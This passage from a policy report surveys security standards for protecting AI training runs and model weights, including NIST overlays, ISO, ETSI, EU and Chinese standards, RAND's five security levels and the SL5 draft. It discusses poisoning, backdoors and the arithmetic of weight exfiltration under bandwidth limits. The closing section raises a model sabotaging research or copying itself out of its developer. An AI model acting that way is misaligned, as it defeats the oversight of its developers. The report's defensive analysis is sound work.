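> A separate service signs the hash of each checkpoint together with the run number and training step. The training software checks the signature and these numbers before it loads the file. No engineer may override a failed check alone.

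Including the run and step numbers stops an intruder from passing off an older, genuine checkpoint as the latest one. The check takes only 20 seconds per file, assuming a reading speed of one gigabyte per second. A training job needs to verify only the file it is about to load, so it avoids the regular checks of a whole supercomputer's storage that Guo and colleagues reasonably called infeasible.

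As evidence for SC-28, an assessor would want the storage settings, the list of accounts that can use the keys, the deletion log, and the results of a search of every connected disk for checkpoints missing from the official inventory. The search is probably the most valuable of these, since stray copies are easy to overlook. The assessor could also copy a checkpoint to a machine without the key and confirm that it will not open.

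For SI-7, the assessor would want a log showing a signature check each time the run resumed. The assessor could also change one byte in a copy of a checkpoint and ask the staff to resume from it. The software should refuse, and the security team should receive an alert. An interview with the engineer on night duty would show whether that engineer knows what to do next.

Suppose a defence contractor fine-tunes the same model to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs. The contractor runs an unclassified system on behalf of a federal agency, so SP 800-53 applies rather than SP 800-171, the shorter catalogue for contractors' own systems. It expects a foreign intelligence service to try to copy or sabotage the model, so it keeps the same controls but changes their settings.

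| Setting | Hospital group | Defence contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered, SC-28 | Checkpoints and fine-tuned weights | The same, plus test results that reveal which vehicles the model misses |
| Location of older copies, SC-28(2) | Encrypted online store | Offline, in a locked vault; only the two newest stay online |
| Storage of keys, SC-28(3) | Separate key service | Tamper-resistant hardware that does not release the keys |
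| Timing of checks, SI-7(1) | Before resuming and before release | The same, plus every server start and once a day |
| Response to a change, SI-7 | Resume from the newest checkpoint that passes | Isolate the servers, preserve evidence and wait for a security officer's approval |
| Checks on starting the servers, SI-7(9) and SI-7(10) | Not added | Verify the start-up process and protect its firmware |

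The last row addresses malicious code that can survive reinstalling the software above it. The contractor also loses more time. If investigators find that tampering began three days earlier, staff have to fetch an older checkpoint from the vault, and the run stays idle until the officer approves a restart. A hospital with no reason to expect spies could hardly justify the delay.

The assessor would ask the contractor for further evidence, including the results of a rehearsed recovery from an offline copy and vault records that match the list of checkpoints.

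Both versions have the same two weaknesses. Encryption does not help once an intruder controls the training job's account, because that account can decrypt the files. A signature shows only that a checkpoint has not changed since the service signed it, so if someone altered the labels on a few hundred images before training, the group would sign and protect a poisoned model.

### How far can adaptation go?

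Overlays are useful mainly because many organisations already apply SP 800-53 controls and, as NIST points out, have procedures for planning and assessing them. The hospital group in the example did not need a new kind of audit to protect its checkpoints. An overlay also highlights differences from the baseline, so a supercomputing centre that already meets the moderate baseline can concentrate on the 60 tailored entries and leave the rest of its programme unchanged.

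However, overlays take longer to write than to adopt. Seventeen people from NIST, national laboratories, the military, NASA and universities drafted the supercomputing overlay, and it still took a year to go from draft to final version. The AI series has gone more than a year without a full public draft.

The catalogue's baselines assume ordinary networked computers, but the catalogue itself is much broader. The main objection, that a catalogue made for office systems cannot supply controls that nobody has invented, is therefore only partly fair as a description of it. SC-31, for instance, requires an organisation to look for covert channels, which are hidden routes for leaking information, and to estimate how much data each could carry. One of its enhancements reduces that capacity, much as a cap on outgoing traffic slows the theft of weights. The January outline also lists differential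 privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what a result reveals about any one person, among its candidates.

NIST also lets an organisation take a substitute control from another source when SP 800-53 has nothing suitable, and it invited reviewers of the outline to propose controls that the catalogue lacks. The SL5 overlay, which is meant to defend against the most capable attackers, also builds on SP 800-53.

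The objection is much stronger where the necessary technique does not exist. Nobody can reliably show that a large model contains no backdoor, or that it has memorised nothing sensitive. A control could require either, but an assessor would have no dependable test for it. Until researchers find one, an overlay can only require indirect safeguards, such as records of who supplied each training example, limits on who can change the data, and tests for known attacks.

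The outline shows the difficulty of adapting existing controls. None of its 11 worked controls changes the wording of a requirement, and almost all the adaptation is in the discussion. SC-5(3) covers detecting attacks that overload a service, and the new guidance extends it to data that could corrupt the model. This is a different kind of attack, and a tool that counts requests will not detect a mislabelled X-ray. The guidance for SA-15(1), on quality metrics, suggests setting acceptable levels of trust in the training data but does not explain how to measure that trust.

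A more ordinary problem is that overlays often leave difficult parameters unspecified. The outline fills in only one, the frequency of vulnerability scans under RA-5. It calls for scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses based on its own risk assessment. Between changes, one hospital could scan weekly and another yearly, and both could claim to follow the overlay.

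## What do international and certifiable standards add?

NIST does not certify organisations against SP 800-53, and few buyers outside the United States have to follow it. A French hospital that rents a training cluster is more likely to ask the operator for an international certificate. Most such certificates are based on management-system standards, which describe how an organisation should run its security work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how managers correct mistakes. A technical specification covers the system itself, such as whether a server refuses to start altered software. An organisation can meet a management-system standard and still run a poorly secured cluster, because the standard leaves it to choose most of the safeguards.

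### What an ISO certificate shows about a training cluster

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. An organisation decides which of its activities the standard will cover, assesses the risks to them and chooses controls. It then compares these with the 93 reference controls in an annex and records which ones it uses, and why it left out the rest, in a "statement of applicability". An outside certification body reads these documents and checks a sample of what staff actually do. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certification body makes shorter visits in between.

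The annex has controls on privileged accounts, backups, deletion and data leakage, all of which could protect checkpoints. It doesn't mention model weights or accelerators, so their protection depends on whether the organisation identified them in its own risk assessment.

Suppose a cloud company holds a certificate for "development and support of the customer portal". The certificate is genuine but doesn't cover the company's cluster. A competitor's certificate does cover its cluster, but its staff rate the takeover of a server's management controller as unlikely, and its managers formally accept the risk. An auditor may not object, because the standard allows organisations to accept risks. A customer of either company would learn more from the scope, the statement of applicability and the risk assessment than from the certificate.

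The certificate still has value because it shows that an outsider has checked for a working system of updates, access reviews and incident handling. Such a system should catch several of the failings that SemiAnalysis found at cloud companies, such as software more than two years out of date.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess how its AI systems could affect people and manage those systems throughout their life. It covers more than security. Its most useful addition for machine learning security is probably a control on recording where data came from, which could help the hospital group in the earlier example trace altered X-ray labels. But the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and does not show that a particular model is free of backdoors.

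### From a British code to a European Standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, the same year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, the specification has 13 principles and 72 trackable items across design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

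ETSI adopted the successor, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the Code and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies. Its promotion to European Standard required national standards bodies to adopt the text and withdraw anything that conflicted with it by 30 September 2026, but does not oblige companies to comply.

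ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) assigns duties to developers, system operators and "data custodians", who control permissions and the integrity of data. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers to create separate environments for development and tuning, to keep non-public training data inside them, and to publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they give to others, so that recipients can check that the files are genuine.

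ETSI requires developers to document where training data from public sources came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. It recommends, but does not require, that the record include at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection. This does not stop poisoning, and ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all. But a developer who hears of a poisoned website can use those details to check whether its pages are in the training set. Tracing poisoned data after the fact is a realistic aim, given how few documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

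The ETSI standard is weaker on theft of model weights. It requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential, but it lets them decide what is proportionate. ETSI also says the document is not designed for academics who build systems only for research and never deploy them. A university laboratory training a model on data about dangerous viruses might fit that description, although its weights would be as valuable to a thief as those of a deployed model.

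### ETSI's specification for computing platforms

EN 304 223 contains little about hardware. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) covers the hardware, basic software and AI tools that others use to train and run models. It is for designers of platforms in data centres and in smaller installations close to users.

One requirement reads "Remote access of an account with root privilege shall be prohibited". A root account can change anything on a machine, so it is the account an intruder would most want. Under this rule, administrators who connect remotely have to use accounts with narrower rights, and an assessor can test the rule by trying to log in as root from another machine.

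Another clause covers shared accelerators. It requires the platform to prevent tenants from using computing power or memory allocated to others and from exceeding their own quotas. It only recommends separating tenants in hardware, which is harder to break than separation in software. It also omits the supercomputing overlay's recommendation to clear an accelerator's memory before the next user gets it.

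ETSI also requires a training platform to be able to recover a training run after a fault or an attack. The platform must detect problems in chips, servers and the network, and resume training once it is working again. ETSI wants the run restored to the moment the abnormality occurred. This works well for a failed chip, but after sabotage it could restore weights that an intruder had already altered. Operators should therefore add a rule that training stays paused until investigators have established when the tampering occurred.

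Some of the most relevant safeguards are only recommendations. The platform "should" support checking a model's integrity before the model answers requests, and "should" protect log entries from later changes. A supplier could leave out both and still meet every mandatory requirement, so a buyer who wants them has to write them into the contract.

### How EU law turns a general duty into detail

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which applies in stages until 2028, requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It does not specify how many tests are enough or what a system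 has to pass. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asks recognised standards bodies to write them and, if it approves the result, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which, according to the European Ombudsman, means it is automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each cited standard therefore has an annex mapping its clauses to those requirements.

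The Commission made its request in May 2023, before the Act was law, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted it. They have already taken one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, through the whole process. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft ("pr" marks a proposed standard). According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, it was due to go out for comment, a stage called the enquiry, in August 2025 but did so in May 2026. The German enquiry closed on 15 July. iTeh forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. If the Commission then took as long as it did over EN 18286, the presumption would begin around mid-April. Until then, a company has to make its own case that it meets Article 15.

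To save time, CEN and CENELEC have adopted an exceptional procedure for AI standards, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Their members normally hold a formal vote after the enquiry, but under this procedure CEN and CENELEC can skip the vote if the enquiry goes well and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, companies could gain legal protection from a text whose known faults have not been corrected. Outsiders would also find it hard to see how the drafters had weighed the objections. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

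The May draft of CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) is much more detailed than Article 15. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving each of the named attacks, and on limiting their consequences. Other clauses cover testing a system's resistance to poisoning and to leaks of confidential information, red-teaming, and the criteria for passing.

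The draft also covers cases where no dependable technique exists. A provider that cannot reasonably use a listed technique may choose another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This spares providers from requirements they cannot meet, but two providers with the same weakness could end up with different safeguards, and the outcome would depend partly on how well each one justified its choice.

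The draft's main limit is that it deliberately excludes conventional security for the underlying computers. It gives advice on managing information security only in a non-binding annex. A company could test its recruitment software thoroughly against crafted résumés while training it on a cluster whose management network is open to other customers. The draft says that ordinary security requirements still apply, but the company has to find them elsewhere.

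### China's thresholds and the cloud industry's matrix

Chinese standards set numerical thresholds where European ones tend to require "appropriate" measures. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued TC260-003, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. A provider must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Staff must also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must pass.

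An assessor can easily check such figures, but they don't measure resistance to attack. "Harmful" content includes political material that the state prohibits, and a poisoned document need not contain anything harmful in this sense. Even a reviewer who could recognise poisoned documents would probably miss them, because a sample of 4,000 items is far smaller than the 100,000-document spot check considered earlier.

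National standards followed in 2025. GB/T 45652 covers the data used for pre-training and fine-tuning, and GB/T 45958 sets out a security framework for AI computing platforms, the same subject as ETSI's TS 104 033. "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, but the requirements for data and services still matter because rules from 2023 require many providers of public generative AI services to pass a security assessment, and TC260's documents describe what providers should examine.

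The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix for companies that want to deal with customers' questions in one place. It sorts controls into 18 domains, from auditing to the management of staff devices. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how companies that train and distribute models can apply each control. The Alliance also runs a public registry, STAR, where companies can publish self-assessments.

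| Document | Written by | What it covers | Certificate | Law that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC | Whatever the organisation includes, which may be training, deployment and hardware | Yes | Some sector rules, such as German ones for energy networks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Management of training and deployment; little on hardware | Yes | No presumption under the AI Act |
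| UK Code of Practice | UK government | Training and deployment | No | None |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Training and deployment; little on hardware | None from ETSI, but a companion guide explains how to assess systems | None |
| TS 104 033 | ETSI | Hardware and platform software for training and deployment | None from ETSI | None |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | CEN-CENELEC | Attacks specific to AI in training and deployment; ordinary infrastructure excluded | Not yet | AI Act, once published and cited |
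| TC260-003 and GB/T 45652 | TC260, China | Training data; TC260-003 also covers public services | Security assessment instead | China's 2023 rules on generative AI |
| GB/T 45958 | TC260, China | Hardware and platform software | None prescribed | None; recommended only |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Training, deployment and cloud infrastructure | Entry in the STAR registry | None |

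### Do so many documents help?

Much of the overlap is harmless, and some is useful. The documents cover different layers, so a company that trains models on rented machines could reasonably want ISO/IEC 27001 for its own organisation, TS 104 033 for the supplier's platform and prEN 18282 for the product. ETSI also included an annex in TS 104 033 that maps the specification to EN 304 223, which should let a supplier use the same evidence for both.

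Differences in wording between the standards cause more trouble than the number of standards. NIST's catalogue uses "control" for any safeguard, while prEN 18282 uses it for measures that limit or manage the consequences of an attack, not those that prevent or detect it. A compliance officer who copies a list of controls from one to the other will misfile most of them. The EU's standards are complicated enough that CEN and CENELEC are preparing a report on how they fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes that report as informative only, with no presumption of conformity.

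Small organisations bear more of the cost of standards. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act. They interviewed 23 organisations, including the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about coping with these standards. Large companies can pay specialists to follow several committees at once, while a start-up has to begin by buying the texts. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German edition of the cybersecurity draft, costs from €149.80 and may change before publication. ETSI's standards are free, which is a good reason for a small developer to start with them.

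Sellers may also choose the document that is easiest to satisfy, and buyers may assume it covers more than it does. A hospital that receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, may believe that someone has tested the supplier's accelerators. No single entry in the table covers the organisation, the platform and attacks on the model in testable detail, so it seems sensible for buyers to ask for evidence on each layer separately.

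Additional general documents would not establish how strong protection must be. Under EN 304 223, a hospital with an encrypted disk and a weapons laboratory with an isolated network could both call their protection of model weights proportionate. ETSI does not specify which attacker either must keep out, so an assessor has no common measure to judge whether the hospital has done too little or the laboratory more than it needs.

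## How strong an attacker should a standard be built for?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a common scale that sorts attackers into five classes, mainly by their staff, time and money, and defines a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. The drafters of a standard could then write "SL3" where ETSI wrote "proportionate protections", and an assessor would know roughly which attacks to test for.

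### Five attackers and five levels

A team led by Sella Nevo interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. After defining the classes, the team listed 38 routes to a model's weights, from out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins, and looked for real cases of each. The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic security.

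The scores determined the level at which each safeguard was introduced. If a route scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for the fourth, the safeguard against it entered at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes follow this pattern, which means states can use them but criminals can't. The team then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add extra layers of defence in case one failed.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget for the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
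|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
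| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds them together with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. A disgruntled engineer has a much smaller budget than ten hackers but already has a login. SL4 covers routine operations by state agencies, and the top countries can each run more than 100 of these a year.

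RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower four levels, which it describes as "likely" to stop their attackers. It says SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve that level.

The budgets indicate rough scale, not exact costs. A state can reuse tools and telephone network access it has already developed, so one more operation may cost it very little.

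The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about defending against the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. An assessor's verdict that a company meets SL2 would therefore have much stronger expert support than a verdict about SL4. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

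The levels also cover only the theft of weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) found no equivalent scale for tampering, so a model could have SL4 protection and still contain a backdoor that came from its training data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels to the techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to train. These techniques are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give one away in a conversation at a conference. The paper suggests that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its techniques. A standard that uses the levels should therefore name the asset each level applies to.

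RAND wrote the levels for the most capable ("frontier") models, but the approach is useful elsewhere. The main threats to the hospital group with the X-ray model are criminals and its own staff, which points to SL3. The group could probably leave out some SL3 measures, since RAND combined those against insiders with those against organised gangs. The defence contractor expects a foreign intelligence service and would start from SL4. Few organisations have reason to go further. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Nevo said that even a "Manhattan Project" for AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project.

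### What developers and the EU aim at

AI companies publish policies that tie security to what a model can do. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), applied a standard called ASL-3 to its more capable models. The standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that devise new attacks for a particular victim. This is close to SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect weights from states, especially if AI research accelerated dramatically.

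Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reports that in 2025 the company planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By RAND's definition, that would leave such a model exposed to criminal syndicates and insiders. Nevo also found that OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Companies revise these policies often, so their targets may have changed since 2025.

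The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, has each signatory define its own security goal instead of requiring a particular RAND level. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The first two groups correspond roughly to SL3. Because the third depends on what the company expects, the hardest decision, whether to defend against states, is largely the company's to make.

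A company's security target also differs from the level it has achieved, and outsiders have little information about the latter. In her May talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few might have had some SL4 measures and others were much further behind. She based this on her own dealings with the companies and said that none of it was public.

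### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 that aims to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first specification, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026 as version 0.1, a preliminary draft that nobody has to follow. The acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

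The draft is a partial overlay on SP 800-53. It covers only measures that an organisation has to start years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker in RAND's fifth category, with about 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The main case is a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which makes it easier to cut the model off from the internet.

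The draft divides the work into five streams, the first of which covers the network. Training, research and internal use of the model all take place on a network with no outside connections. Systems that need the weights themselves run in smaller isolated areas of this network called "weight enclaves", each of which must fit within a single site. Staff cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave, and every program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it enters. Experiments designed by the model run outside the enclaves, in confined environments where code needs less review.

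The wider network may link several sites. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

Physical security, the second stream, borrows from the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. Equipment that can reach protected information must be inside a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows. People enter through two interlocking sets of doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, and shielding stops radio signals from escaping. The racks that process weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

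The machine stream requires accelerators that can protect data even when an intruder controls the host server. The chip would hold its own keys, block the server from reading its memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips and run only signed code. It would also use attestation to prove which firmware it had started. Signed code isn't enough, because an attacker could combine approved operations to extract data. Current products don't meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate with chip makers well before then.

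The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a background disclosure modelled on the form for US security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and their references. Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth must also accept restrictions on later jobs. Only people at the fifth level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Important operations on the weights need two people's approval.

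The supply chain stream covers the usual inventories, inspections and checks for counterfeit parts. A company would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for instance by trying to load unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues treat training data as part of the supply chain. Outside data must stay in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the software flags.

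### A speed limit on outgoing data

The most unusual safeguard is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues attach it to SC-7(10), the exfiltration control that NIST's January outline applied only to deployment and maintenance. The SL5 draft also applies that control to training. The limit is in hardware, so it should hold even if an intruder has taken over the software undetected.

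The time to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits. The table compares copying times with the amount of ordinary text that the same connection could carry, assuming 3,000 one-byte characters per page.

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy the weights | Time if compression shrinks them tenfold | Pages of text per second |
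|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 417,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 42 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 93 days | 4 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 2.5 years | 0.4 |

These times assume that the thief can use the full capacity of a single connection without interruption. In practice, other traffic would compete for that capacity and lengthen the theft. They also assume that the thief needs all the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

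A thief can compress a model more heavily than a company serving customers can, because the thief can accept a file that is slow to unpack or a copy that performs slightly worse. The tenfold compression in the table is only an illustration, but if a thief achieved it, the limit would have to be 100 kilobits per second to give the protection that 1 megabit per second seemed to give without compression.

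The SL5 draft assumes an attacker who may work for years, so a limit that delays the theft by 93 days is enough only if someone detects it in that time. Thiergart and colleagues set no figure for the limit and leave each organisation to choose one that suits its model and its attackers. They also require monitoring of the traffic. A limit of 10 kilobits per second would delay the theft by 2.5 years even if the attacker compressed the model tenfold, and by then the model would probably be old. But it would let through only one page every 2.4 seconds for the entire company.

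Whether a limit is tolerable depends mostly on who uses the model. Forty pages a second is plenty for a research team that exchanges only text with the model, but not for one that needs images or video. A public service that sent a million people one page a minute each would need 400 megabits per second for the answers alone, enough to copy the weights in under six hours. A thief who controlled the server could also hide the weights in ordinary answers and collect them through many fake accounts, which is the case that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* examines. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for other controls where it isn't.

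RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, both sides seem to have been right, but about different kinds of use.

A company can use less of its outbound data allowance by doing more processing inside the enclave. The SL5 draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out an answer, or sending a summary of results instead of the raw data.

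Training across several sites is much harder to reconcile with the limit. The sites have to exchange weight updates, and a full set can be as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, one uncompressed exchange would take 93 days. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires anything above the limit to travel on encrypted drives under guard. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative arrangement in which sites train separately and exchange updates by courier once a day. Developers that have spent heavily on fibre between data centres would lose much of the benefit.

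The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the calculation is only as reliable as the searches at the door and the rule that nobody works alone.

### Vetting, hostile data and long-distance links

Thiergart and colleagues are open about three problems that they have not solved.

The group doubts that a private company can vet its staff well enough. An employer can check public records and interview referees, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign agent. Privacy law in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict later monitoring, and the group has not yet decided how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard. It considers its five-level scheme the closest the private sector can get to government clearance.

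The second problem is hostile data. The draft requires screening for poisoned examples and for inputs that manipulate a model, but Thiergart and colleagues state that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They ask companies to keep samples of the hostile data they catch, record which detector version cleared each item, and rescan old data when better detectors are available. Until detection improves, the staging area lets companies delay and examine data but gives no assurance that the data are clean. This may be the weakest part of the design against an attacker who wants to sabotage a model rather than steal it.

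They are also unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand an attack by a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If none can, large transfers between sites will have to go by courier, and training across sites may become impossible.

A smaller question the drafters raise is whether a company's approval of its own buildings gives meaningful assurance. Government officials normally approve rooms for secret material, but under the draft the company's security chief would do so. This probably gives outsiders little assurance, because the security chief works for the company that needs the approval.

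### Would SL5 slow research or require state powers?

Many developers would object that these measures would ruin their productivity, and Thiergart partly agrees. In her 2025 talk, she argued that US clearance procedures are too slow for the AI industry and that dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would cost too much. Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Partly for this reason, the SL5 draft allows city offices to join the secure network and reserves the strictest rules for the enclaves.

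Nevo argues that the United States should create the option of SL5 without using it yet. Developing secure chips and buildings does not in itself slow research, and a company could switch to them once its models became important enough. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch within six months of deciding to.

This is a good argument for starting the preparations, although shielded buildings are expensive. It is less convincing about the switch itself, which would hinder research just as a company was close to automating its work, when its rivals would probably be close too. Nevo explains elsewhere in the same essay that companies underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a breach, and because a company that spends heavily on its own falls behind. The same pressure would tempt each of them to put off the switch. A voluntary standard can make SL5 possible,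 but companies are more likely to use it if they are all obliged to.

The SL5 Task Force predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the present path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI research has become automated. According to MATS, a research training programme, the task force is now building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

Another objection is that no company can defend itself against a state without a state's powers. RAND largely agreed in 2024, when it wrote that the full set of SL5 measures would probably need help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues write that this community could help with vetting through classified contracts, shared intelligence and new legal authority. Nevo goes much further and proposes data centres that the government would own and run with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions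 of dollars. He would also have intelligence agencies test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws and physical intrusion. He cites nuclear power as a precedent for laws that let private employers screen their staff more deeply.

A company can build the enclaves, limit outgoing data and put security requirements in its contracts with chip makers without waiting for the government. But only a government can supply vetting against intelligence files and testing by people with a state's skills. A standard could mark those requirements separately, so that an assessor doesn't record a company as having met a requirement it had no means of meeting.

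State help also carries a risk. RAND notes that its analysis mostly concerns foreign spies, and that a company would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government used state powers against domestic organisations.

### Proposals for a phased national standard

Since SL5 is out of reach for now, several proposals would tighten requirements in steps. IAPS, after consulting 21 experts, recommends that NIST work with industry and with intelligence and defence agencies to develop a standard for AI data centres. The first phase would record current best practice, and later phases would add stricter requirements until the standard protects against skilled state attackers. Governments could then refer to the standard when they buy computing or approve chip exports, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and customers.

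*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes that security rules grow stricter and more formal as models become more capable, with support from state agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5. Banerjee and Aarne want voluntary NIST guidance on tampering, which would fill the gap that RAND's levels leave.

Phasing has a weakness if each phase waits for the one before, because a data centre built for the first phase may have the wrong walls for the last. IAPS itself observes that security is cheaper to build in than to add later. The SL5 draft instead starts with whatever takes longest. The two approaches are compatible if the first phase contains ordinary controls for immediate use and a short list of early decisions, such as choosing a site that the operator can shield later and including security features in chip contracts. RAND recommended a similar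 approach in 2024 for organisations that need to move up several security levels within a few years.

Nevo also suggests phasing the construction, beginning with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes such a site in detail. Its design uses connections that physically carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as intended. Users would have to accept limited connections and fixed software. This partly answers a question Thiergart raised in 2025 about whether anyone could still use a model at SL5.

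### When the attacker is the model

RAND's five attacker classes cover only people. Thiergart and colleagues add that a model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, which they call a distinct form of insider threat. Many of the same defences would help, since a limit on outgoing data works whether a person or a model sends it. But version 0.1 leaves measures designed for a misbehaving model to later revisions.

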